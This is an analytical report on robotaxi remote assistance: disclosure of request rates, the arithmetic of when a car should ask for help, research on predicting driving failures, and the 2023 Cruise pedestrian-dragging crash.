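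Obstacle cases became about 140 times rarer relative to all the others. Given Motional's explanation, the most likely cause seems to be a real fall in obstacle cases, but the company may also have changed its routes or triggers over four years, or added new reasons for asking. Markey's office also notes that Motional's cars typically operated with a person on board, who could have dealt with some obstacles before an assistant did.

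Motional adds that plans reviewed by its assistants can become training data, which should reduce the need for help later. This gives a developer some reason to tolerate unnecessary requests for a while, because even the approval of a plan that was already correct gives the engineers a labelled example.

### What 70 assistants can tell us about the request rate

Waymo's staffing figures are the closest the letters come to a request rate. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treated them as an important clue to how often the cars request help, which Waymo had until then kept confidential. In February 2026, Waymo had roughly 70 people on duty for its 3,000 cars, supporting more than 4 million miles and more than 400,000 rides a week.

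Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. That is at most 106 seconds of attention per ride, or just under 11 seconds per mile. If each request took 30 seconds to answer and the assistants were never idle, they could have answered one request for every 2.8 miles the fleet drove, or about 3.5 per ride. If they spent only a tenth of their time answering requests, they would have answered one every 28 miles.

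The 30 seconds and the tenth are assumptions, because Waymo publishes neither the average handling time nor how busy its staff are. It says only that an interaction typically lasts seconds, and a shorter handling time would let staff answer more requests. But the 70 people include the Event Response Team, which also deals with collisions and arranges towing. The calculation leaves out requests that the car withdraws before anyone opens them. We can rule out a fleet that needs minutes of human attention on every ride, but not one that sends several brief requests per ride.

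The figures are also out of date. Waymo served six cities when it wrote to Markey and 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that the company was still not disclosing its exact fleet sizes.

### Should companies publish their request rates?

Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues that cars that often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that lawmakers, regulators and the public need to know how often cars need help to understand the risks. Its report singles out Tesla, partly because the company's assistants can drive its cars.

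Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate the companies, but his letter accepts that remote assistance is "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. A high request rate could therefore result from a cautious trigger setting as easily as from a weak driving system. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, also defends remote assistance as a safeguard. He compares a request for help to a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher, and considers it good design for a system to recognise the limits of its understanding. He still faults the industry for preferring not to draw attention to its use of remote staff.

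Koopman has criticised the companies' accounts of remote assistance for years, but he argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that counting requests works against safety if it creates pressure to minimise them. If the press ranked companies by request rate, for example, the easiest way to climb the ranking would be to relax the thresholds, and nobody outside the company would see the extra missed requests. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman asks instead about the assistants' qualifications, licences and accountability. His main concern is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe.

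The companies differed in how they explained withholding their rates. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and described operational details in general as proprietary. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Tesla's letter has no answer to question 1(c) and ends with a general reference to trade secrets. Motional and Zoox gave no rate and no specific reason. May Mobility and Waymo argued at more length for withholding theirs.

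Waymo told Markey that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its ADS performs. It also said that the data he wanted would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. Both could be true if the first claim refers to a bare total and the second to a rate per mile in each city, which reveals much more. But Markey had suggested a rate per mile or per trip. Waymo keeps such figures by city and time of day to plan its staffing, and in the same letter it cites a falling rate per mile as evidence that its ADS is improving, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the number of requests is not material.

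May Mobility makes a stronger objection, that companies don't measure these things in a standard way, so their numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. The letters support this. Waymo's requests include simple checks on whether a car is occupied or clean, and Tesla's assistants also take calls from riders, so a count of everything that reaches an assistant would combine requests about dirty seats with requests about closed roads.

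In a footnote to the February letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo remote operator who said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. Markey's office calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear, but the most likely explanation is that Waymo and the operator were counting different events.

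A common definition would solve part of this problem, so May Mobility's objection also supports creating one. The definition would have to specify both what counts as a request for help and the unit used to measure the rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so someone would need to decide whether a request from an empty car counts towards the rate per trip. These problems are solvable, and Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, published rates in 2023.

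Even with identical definitions, different thresholds could make the comparison misleading. The table shows three invented companies whose cars each meet 100 difficult scenes over the same distance.

| Company | Scenes the ADS would get wrong | Requests | Requests that prevent a mistake | False requests | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sensitive trigger | 10 | 60 | 9 | 51 | 1 |
| B, same software, lax trigger | 10 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
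| C, better software | 2 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Company B has the same software as company A and makes six times as many uncaught mistakes, but its request rate makes it look five times as autonomous. B and C have the same request rate, although B misses six requests and C misses none. Judging the three companies by request rate alone would therefore rank B, the most dangerous, equal to C, the safest.

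The second half of Markey's question would help somewhat. If assistants change the plan only when the car would otherwise have made a mistake, they change it in 15% of requests at A, 33% at B and 17% at C. B's higher figure would suggest that its cars ask only when they are already in serious difficulty, which is a reason to look for missed requests. But the figures for A and C are almost the same, even though their software differs. To tell all three apart, an investigator would need the number of missed requests, which session counts don't include.

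A request rate would still show how many assistants a growing fleet needs and how much spare capacity there is when many cars request help at once. It could also reveal a trend within one company, provided the company disclosed when it changed its triggers. Otherwise, an outsider could not tell better driving from a relaxed threshold. Markey therefore has a good case for collecting the figure, but it would not measure a car's "true level of autonomy", as he hopes it would.

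The companies could share the rates with a regulator and still keep them confidential. Aurora offered Markey's staff a private briefing, and Waymo objected specifically to putting the data in a letter that might be published without legal protection. A confidential report to NHTSA would meet that objection and might reduce the pressure that worries Koopman, but the public still wouldn't get the figure that Markey says it deserves.

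Markey's proposed AV Safety Data Act would have NHTSA require companies to report their miles, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Mandate AV Companies Report Traffic Safety Data*, 2026). In March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a further bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance. A count of stoppages would probably include cars that stood in traffic waiting for an answer, but not cars that requested help while moving and drove on, or cars that should have requested help and didn't.

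## Choosing the threshold: the arithmetic and the experiments on predicting failure

A car that is unsure of its plan can carry on or ask a person, and each choice has an average cost. Comparing the two costs gives a basic rule for where to put the threshold. The rule uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the vehicle's own plan is wrong.
- q is the chance that the vehicle acts wrongly even after asking, for example because the assistant misreads the scene.
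- H is the harm that a wrong action does.
- c is the cost of asking, including the assistant's time and the delay to the passenger and to the traffic behind.

Carrying on alone costs pH on average. Asking costs c every time, plus an average of qH for the wrong actions that still happen. Asking is therefore cheaper when pH is greater than c + qH. Dividing by H gives the rule:

p > q + c/H

Suppose H is 1,000, c is 2 and q is 0.005, with H and c in the same invented unit. The threshold is then 0.005 + 2/1,000 = 0.007, so the car should ask whenever its plan has more than a 0.7% chance of being wrong. If the assistants are busy and the longer wait raises c to 30, the threshold rises to 0.035.

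A scene with a 2% chance of a wrong plan falls between those two values. Carrying on costs 20 on average, while asking costs 7 when answers are quick and 35 when they are slow. The car should therefore ask at quiet hours and carry on at busy ones, so a single threshold for the whole day will be wrong for part of it.

Of the two terms, only c/H shrinks as the stakes rise. If H is 100,000, the threshold is about 0.005, nearly all of it q, so improving the answers lowers it far more than reducing c does. For a mistake that does little harm, such as picking the slower of two lanes, c/H makes up most of the threshold and the car should rarely ask.

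### What the rule leaves out

Besides carrying on or asking, the car can slow down. In the 2% scene, suppose that slowing down costs 1 and cuts the chance of a wrong action to 0.4%. The average cost is then 1 + 4 = 5, lower than the 20 for carrying on or the 7 for asking. The car can also slow down while it asks, which gives the assistant longer to reply.

The rule also uses one figure for the harm of every mistake. Stopping for an empty bag does less harm than driving into a trench, so a real calculation would have to weigh each possible mistake by its own harm. Some software errors do no harm. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that software often mispredicts how other road users will move, and they built a monitor that looks only for the mispredictions that would harm the vehicle's plan. A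 car that asked for help after every wrong prediction would send many false requests, for example about cyclists who would never come near it.

Finally, c depends on what the other cars are doing. Each request makes the queue for an assistant a little longer, so a car that counts only its own waiting time will ask too often.

### When few scenes need help

Even a good detector sends mostly false requests if the car rarely needs help. Suppose the car needs help in 1 scene out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those scenes but also requests help in 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 scenes, the car needs help in 100, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also requests help in 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 5,090 requests, or about 2%, are needed.

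The detector may still be worth having. After an alarm, the chance that the plan is wrong is about 1.9%, up from 0.1%. That is above the 0.7% threshold for quick answers but below the 3.5% threshold for slow ones. If the cars never ask, their mistakes cost 100,000 over the 100,000 scenes. With the detector and quick answers, the total falls to about 41,000. With slow answers it rises to about 183,000, so never asking would be better.

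Catching more of the scenes that need help hardly changes the share of requests that are needed. A detector that caught all 100 of those scenes would still send 4,995 false requests. For half of its requests to be needed, the detector would have to fire on only about 1 in 1,050 ordinary scenes instead of 1 in 20.

False requests can also cause mistakes. At the assumed error rate of 0.5%, the answers to 4,995 false requests would cause about 25 wrong actions in scenes the car would have handled correctly, unless the car's own check caught them. By comparison, the detector misses 5 scenes.

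### Confidence and error rates

The rule uses p, but driving software produces a confidence score, which may not match how often the software is right. A score is calibrated if the software is right in 99% of the scenes that it scores at 99%. If it is right in only 96% of those scenes, the car sets p at 0.01 when the true value is 0.04. With slow answers and a threshold of 0.035, the car would continue when it should ask for help.

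A neural network that classifies objects usually ends with a step called softmax, which turns its raw outputs into positive scores that add up to 1, as probabilities do. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation written at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, notes that these scores are not proper probabilities and don't measure how uncertain the model is. Training rewards the network for pushing the score of the right answer towards 1, and it can keep doing this on its training examples long after it has stopped getting better at new ones.

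Engineers can correct some of this afterwards. In temperature scaling, they divide the raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that the scores match the error rates on data the network has not trained on. When there are only two possible answers, this leaves the scenes in the same order from least to most certain, so a developer could get the same requests by moving the threshold instead. Calibration helps the developer choose the threshold, but it doesn't make the score any better at separating good plans from bad ones.

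Unfamiliar scenes are the hardest because the developer has no past errors on them to compare the scores with. The network has to choose among the categories it was trained on, and it may label a horse-drawn carriage a van with high confidence. A second network that learns to predict failures has the same weakness. TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* says the university's own method can recognise situations at the limits of the system only if it has encountered them before.

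The car could instead measure how unusual a scene looks and ask for help when that measure passes a threshold. In an experiment by Richter and Roy that Kuhn reviews, a small self-driving car recognised as unfamiliar every hallway it had not trained in, and slowed down there. But the new buildings often looked very different from the training ones, with floors of another colour, for instance. Novelty on a road tends to be local and brief, such as one strange object entering an ordinary street.

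Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested the idea on two driving networks. They used a standard measure called AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. For a network that plans the car's path, two novelty scores reached 0.500 and 0.526, little or no better than guessing. For a network that draws a map of the lanes, the best novelty score reached 0.729. One plausible reason for the poor result with the planner is that an ordinary-looking junction can be harder to drive through than a strange-looking empty street.

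### Setting a threshold from held-out data

Conformal prediction lets a developer choose a threshold without assuming that the model's confidence is accurate. The developer sets aside examples with known outcomes, measures how far the model's predictions were from those outcomes, and sets the threshold at the level that would have caught the desired share of those examples.

Suppose a developer has 99 held-out driving plans that led to a collision and wants to miss at most 10% of such plans in future. The developer scores each plan as 1 minus the collision probability the model gave it, so a plan given a 3% chance of collision scores 0.97. A higher score means a worse miss. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.97, the monitor must raise an alarm whenever the model gives a collision a chance of 3% or more.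 This threshold works even though the 3% is wrong as a probability.

The method guarantees that the monitor has at least a 90% chance of flagging a new plan that would cause a collision. This holds for any model and a limited number of examples, but only if the examples are exchangeable with the new case, which means roughly that the new case could just as well have been one of them. A move to another city, a software update that changes the scores, or the first snow of the winter can break this condition.

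The 90% is also an average over all dangerous plans, so a monitor could miss every plan that involves a rare hazard and still meet its target by catching nearly all the others. Stricter guarantees require many more examples. To guarantee that a monitor misses at most 1 dangerous plan in 1,000, a developer needs at least 999 examples. If 1 scene in 1,000 needs help, finding that many means searching about a million scenes.

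In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They gave a front-camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it to two general-purpose models, Qwen and Cosmos, and asked whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. They then calibrated the answers, using separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths and giving more weight to held-out scenes that resembled the current one. They aimed to flag 90% of unsafe paths.

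| Model | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration brought both models close to the target, but it also led to alarms on about half of the safe paths. The conformal guarantee covers only missed dangers, so a monitor with a weak signal can meet it by flagging nearly everything. When Marques and colleagues replaced their improved risk score with the models' own answers, the monitor flagged more than 99% of the unsafe paths but also at least 95% of the safe ones.

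They accept that their data may not satisfy exchangeability. The 40,455 frames came from only 90 simulated drives, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. They tested fairly, using scenarios they had kept out of the calibration, but every scenario involved one of three hazards (a vehicle braking hard, pedestrians on the road, or a wall), so the results provide little evidence about other hazards.

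A developer can also use held-out data to limit false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which deals with robots that follow spoken or written instructions, sets its threshold using successful runs, which limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. The limit again depends on exchangeability, and the held-out runs cannot include a task the robot has never tried. A driverless fleet can collect the data for this version much more easily, since nearly every trip is a success, but this version doesn't guarantee any limit on missed requests.

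When the conditions hold, the guarantee works as the theory predicts. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), an alert for test pilots missed fewer failures than the limit its designers had chosen, even though each training set had only 50 unsafe runs. The alert gave 0.25 seconds of warning, which is too little for a remote assistant, who takes seconds to reply.

### Predicting a failure seconds ahead

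The first large experiments trained one network to predict when another would fail at driving. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into thirds. They trained a driving network on the first third, then compared the speed and steering it predicted on the second third with the human driver's. They recorded a failure wherever either differed too much, and trained a second network to predict such failures up to 2 seconds ahead. They tested both networks on the last third. Splitting the data matters because a network makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data.

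They then compared two hypothetical ways of handing control to a human driver for the same total time, either in the riskiest scenes or at regular intervals. With the human driving 10% of the time, choosing the riskiest scenes improved safety over regular handovers by 6.9% under their strictest definition of failure, which allowed a difference of 2 km/h or 5 degrees of steering. The gain was 52.5% under their loosest definition, which allowed 5 km/h or 10 degrees. The learned predictor also beat a method that switches off random parts of the driving network and measures how much its output varies.

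Their definition of failure, though, counts a car as failing if it goes straight on while the driver turns left, which is not necessarily a mistake. The driving network often "failed" at intersections, partly because it had no information about which way the driver meant to turn. Needing help for 10% of driving time is also a lot, since one remote person could serve at most ten cars.

BMW's test drives provided more realistic failures. As the company's development cars drove themselves around Munich, either the safety driver at the wheel or the car's safety system could end the automated driving, which engineers call a disengagement. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on the ten seconds before each disengagement. It used only the car's motion and the number of objects detected, and predicted disengagements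 up to 7 seconds ahead with an accuracy above 80%. Later that year, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, added camera images and reported more than 85% accuracy at 7 seconds, with false alarms on 20% of normal sequences. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, found that the sequence of paths the car plans can also help predict failures.

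Kuhn's dissertation combines all three. It uses 2,549 disengagements and an equal number of randomly chosen normal sequences, about 14 hours in all. Average accuracy was 78.8% using only the car's motion, 79.6% using only its planned paths, 85.1% using only its camera images, and 89.1% using all three together. The combined method predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead and raised false alarms on fewer than 15% of normal sequences.

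Seven seconds could be long enough for a remote assistant to answer. At 50 km/h the car covers about 97 metres in that time, compared with 28 metres in the 2 seconds that Hecker and colleagues allowed. But half of Kuhn's sequences end in a disengagement, a far larger share than on the road. The cars also drove faster on average in the normal sequences, so the network may have partly learned to recognise slow city traffic. A developer would have to test the method on long, unselected drives before using it.

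A disengagement reflects the judgement of a cautious person or safety system, and in many cases the car would not have done anything wrong without it. The data also depend on that person, because a driverless car has nobody aboard to mark the moments when it should have disengaged.

More recently, Advani and colleagues compared monitors that used the internal workings of a planning network with monitors that used only the car's motion, its route command and its planned path. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres, on average, from an expert driver's path over three seconds. The monitor with internal access reached an AUROC of 0.868 and the simpler one 0.924. Adding the internal data to the simpler monitor brought no clear improvement. This suggests that developers could build a trigger without access to the internals of the driving software, which fits the results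 from BMW's cars.

Their other results are less encouraging. When failure meant passing within 1 metre of another road user, both kinds of monitor scored only about 0.70. When it meant ending up at the wrong angle, the route command alone scored 0.795, because turning is harder than driving straight. Within sharp turns, every monitor was close to guessing. A trigger that worked this way would make the car ask for help at corners in general, with little ability to pick out the ones the car was about to get wrong.

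The next table applies the earlier arithmetic to three of these experiments. It shows what share of alarms would be necessary if only 1 scene in 1,000 required help and the detectors worked as well on the road as in their tests. For Advani and colleagues, the table uses a setting that flags the riskiest 20% of frames, which cut the failure rate among the remaining frames from 31.4% to about 17%.

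| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms on other scenes | Share of alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Kuhn, 7 seconds ahead | 86% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Advani and colleagues, motion and planned path | 57% | 3% | 1.7% |
| Marques and colleagues, Cosmos uncalibrated | 39% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Marques and colleagues, Cosmos calibrated | 88% | 45% | 0.2% |

The experiments define scenes and failures differently, so the detectors can't be ranked from the table. But with the threshold of 0.7% from the first example, Kuhn's alarms would not quite justify a request, and those of the calibrated Cosmos model would be far from justifying one. A car could still use such alarms to trigger a milder response, like easing off the accelerator. Marques and colleagues similarly suggest that the roughly one frame in three that their method labels as both possibly safe and possibly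 unsafe could trigger a different response from a plain alarm.

### Asking early or waiting for more information

A car that asks for help early has less information to base its decision on. *Car that Knows Before You Do* (2015), a paper on predicting what human drivers will do next, describes the same dilemma. When a system's certainty has just crossed the threshold, it can act at once or wait for more information. Drivers in that work sometimes looked around as if about to change lanes but then stayed in their lane, which made an early prediction wrong.

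For a request, the choice depends on how many doubts clear up without help and on the cost of asking late. Suppose a car sees ten sets of roadworks from a distance, each with a 2% chance that its plan is wrong. With the values from the first example, asking about all ten while still moving costs 10 × (2 + 5) = 70. If the car waits until it is closer, nine turn out to be simple and the tenth has a 20% chance of a wrong plan. The car asks only about that one, but must stop in its lane to wait for the answer. If the stop raises c to 30, the total is 35, and waiting is better. If the stop holds up a busy road and raises c to 100, the total is 105, and the car should have asked early.

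Smoothing a detector's output is another way of waiting for more information. Kuhn's network for the car's motion makes ten predictions a second, and some are wrong because of bumps in the road. He averages the most recent predictions, over periods of 1 to 5 seconds, so the network predicts a failure only when the average passes 50%. As with a persistence setting, a longer period removes more false alarms but shortens the warning.

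### Flagging generously and letting a person reject

A developer can also accept the false alarms and make each one very quick to dismiss. Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, published by SAE International, designed a system that treats every doubtful pedestrian as someone about to cross. The car prepares to brake, and the person only has to reject wrong detections. The researchers argue that people are bad at noticing what a system has missed, so the system should miss as little as possible. If the person does nothing, the car brakes, which delays the trip but should hurt nobody.

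They tested this with 18 people in a driving simulator. The participants sat behind a steering wheel as operators inside the car and played Tetris on a phone while the car drove itself at up to 50 km/h. An alarm sounded 6 seconds before the car would begin to brake for a pedestrian. Some pedestrians were standing by a parked vehicle and did not intend to cross, so the participant was supposed to keep the car moving. Others wanted to cross, in which case the participant was not supposed to intervene.

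Each participant tried four ways of responding. In two of them, the participant overrode the braking with the accelerator pedal, once with a display of what the car had recognised and once without. In the other two, the participant corrected the car's reading of the pedestrian, either with a button on the steering wheel or by touching the pedestrian on a screen.

| Method | Correct outcomes | Drove on although the pedestrian wanted to cross |
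|---|---|---|
| Pedal, no display | 89% | 4 of 54 |
| Pedal, with display | 87% | 6 of 54 |
| Button | 79% | 8 of 53 |
| Touchscreen | 91% | 4 of 53 |

The touchscreen gave the best accuracy and the steadiest speed, and participants found both the button and the screen less work than the pedal. The button did worst, probably because people had to look at the display and then act somewhere else. Kuribayashi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety, which they measured by how close in time the car came to hitting a crossing pedestrian.

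The last column is the most important for a driverless car. Even with the touchscreen, the car failed to yield to about 1 in 13 of the people who wanted to cross. Leaving the car alone would have been safe every time, so in those cases the request for help created the danger. The basic rule misses this because it uses a single figure for harm. Here the car's own plan can only waste a few seconds, but a wrong answer from a person can injure someone, so having a person reject false detections mainly saves time and adds some risk. The design relies on the car to detect the pedestrian again at close range and brake hard whatever the person has said, but the researchers did not build this backup for the experiment. They also note that participants found it hard to judge what simulated pedestrians wanted, so people may make fewer such mistakes with real ones.

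They also did not build the part that decides which pedestrians to ask about. They marked one pedestrian at a time as doubtful and everyone else as certain. On a crowded street, a system that flags every doubtful pedestrian could ask about several people at once, and the experiment does not show how many requests that would produce or how well someone in a distant office would answer them. A few participants said they trusted the system less when it asked about pedestrians who did not look risky to them, and a trigger set to ask readily would often do that.

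## Cruise in 2023: frequent requests, and a crash after which the car moved on its own

In 2023, robotaxis run by Cruise, a company General Motors had bought in 2016, requested remote help every few miles. That October, one of them began a manoeuvre before anyone at the remote centre could look at the scene, and dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street.

Cruise's driverless service never recovered. California suspended its driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped the fleet two days later. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

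### A request every few miles

On 3 November 2023, the New York Times reported that workers intervened to assist Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, citing two people familiar with the company's operations. It also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each car. Gizmodo observed that the story gave little detail about what the interventions involved.

Vogt replied that weekend on the forum Hacker News. He did not dispute the figure, but he said it measured how often a car opened a session with the remote centre. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* relays CNBC's account of his comments, in which he said that cars often opened a session before they were certain they needed help, and resolved many of these themselves before a person looked. Waymo later said the same of its own cars. Vogt said many other sessions were confirmation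 requests that took seconds, and that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time overall. CNBC's headline gave an interval of four to five miles, so the more frequent end of the range comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

"Every few miles" and "2 to 4% of the time" can describe the same sessions, even though the first suggests constant help and the second very little. The table shows how long an average session would have to last for both figures to be true, assuming a car averages 10 mph in San Francisco, including stops at traffic lights.

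| Distance between requests | Driving time between requests | Session length at 2% | Session length at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 miles | 15 minutes | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 5 miles | 30 minutes | 36 seconds | 72 seconds |

These session lengths are plausible for someone looking at a scene and answering a question. They assume an average speed of 10 mph, at which the request rate would be two to four per vehicle-hour. At 15 mph, every session in the table would be a third shorter.

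Session lengths probably vary widely. If sessions average 36 seconds and half of them resolve on their own after 5 seconds, the other half must average 67 seconds. It is also unclear from Vogt's comment whether a session's length includes the wait for a free assistant. If it doesn't, the cars spent more than 2 to 4% of their time needing an answer.

Cruise's staffing was consistent with his figure. The company employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, and said the assistants gave navigation advice and did not steer. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time would keep one assistant busy for 30% of a shift. Twenty cars at 4% would keep the assistant busy for 80%, which is high but possible.

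Staffing one remote assistance post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. With one assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars, that is between 0.21 and 0.28 assistants per car. They would make up less than a fifth of the reported 1.5 workers per car. The others presumably did jobs such as cleaning, charging and recovering cars.

### Why Cruise did not try to ask less often

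Vogt wrote that the rate was already low enough that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that human review was useful in some situations. He had taken a similar view before, answering "Why?" when an interviewer asked whether Cruise could eventually remove remote human oversight, according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*.

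A rough calculation supports him on wages. If an assistant costs $30 an hour (an invented figure) and looks after 15 to 20 cars, each car's share is $1.50 to $2 an hour. Halving requests would save at most $1 per vehicle-hour, even if the company could cut its staff in proportion. A missed request could easily cost more than that, so under the cost rule in the previous section, it makes sense for a car to ask for help on fairly weak grounds.

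Besides adding to wages, a request for help delays the people behind the car if it stops in its lane to wait for an answer, and Cruise did not pay for their time. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) describes tension between Cruise and San Francisco over cars that obstructed emergency crews and blocked roads, but he does not say how many of those cars were waiting for remote assistants. If many were, the city would have been better off with fewer requests than was best for Cruise, or with cars that asked earlier, while they could still keep moving.

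Critics took the same numbers as evidence that the cars were not really driverless. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, quoted the safety researcher Missy Cummings as saying that remote operators might be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving". A commenter on his post accused companies of fraudulently using remote staff to appear more capable than they were.

I think the critics were right that Cruise's service depended on people. Its fleet opened a session every few miles and could not have run for long without the remote centre, and the public learned how frequent the sessions were from a newspaper. But the figures do not show that people were secretly driving the cars. Someone who gives advice for half a minute in every half hour is not driving, and some sessions ended before anyone had looked at them.

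Vogt said that "many" sessions resolved themselves, but he did not say how many, or how often a person changed what the car was going to do. The second figure would have settled much of this argument, because the published figures fit both a cautious trigger and weak software. Cruise had a cautious trigger if assistants simply approved the car's plan in 95% of the sessions they answered, but weak software if they corrected it in half of them.

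### The crash of 2 October 2023

Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). In it, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examines what Cruise knew and what it told regulators. In a redacted annex, the engineering consultancy Exponent analyses the technical causes. Cruise hired both firms, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel was also working for General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

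At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, where it meets Market Street. Their light turned green and both moved off. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and fled.

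The table counts seconds from when the Cruise car hit her. The times are Exponent's, except for when the remote assistants connected, which Koopman worked out from Quinn Emanuel's report.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
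| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands because something is occupying the road ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car's video and sound |
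| 5.8 | Wheel-speed readings disagree, and the car begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. It judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical of what the car did in the preceding seconds. The car had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way, so it did not slow down when they collided a few feet away.

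Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and, after the first stop, would not have driven on without investigating.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Cruise's software had a separate system for handling collisions. It combined several streams of data and registered a collision when they exceeded a threshold that varied with the circumstances. It then estimated the collision's severity, partly from the type of object and the side of the car that had hit it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says that, depending on that estimate, the car would in many cases pull over out of traffic and in others stop and stay where it was.

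On 2 October the system detected the collision but got its location wrong. It estimated the point of impact from the positions of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors used for this could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore recorded a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one, so it triggered an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

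The software had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but that did not affect whether the car moved, because after a collision the system treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user. Better recognition of people would not have kept the car still unless the software had also located her correctly.

It took a second error for the car to move. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where an outermost lane stop was supposed to take it. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled on the car's map, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. If either the location of the impact or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable and that such a system has to cope with them.

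Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet, or one block, in search of a place to pull over. This one stopped after 20 feet because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault in the car. A fault trigger of the kind described earlier therefore ended a manoeuvre that the collision system had wrongly started, although neither the trigger nor the collision system had detected the woman under the car.

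### What the remote assistants saw

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a three-second video to the remote centre in Arizona, and assistants connected to its live video and sound. One later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another said the car "was already pulling over to the side".

These accounts are second-hand. A Cruise employee wrote them down when interviewing the two assistants on 10 and 12 October. Quinn Emanuel learned of the accounts only after Cruise's mass redundancies in December. One assistant then declined an interview and the other did not reply.

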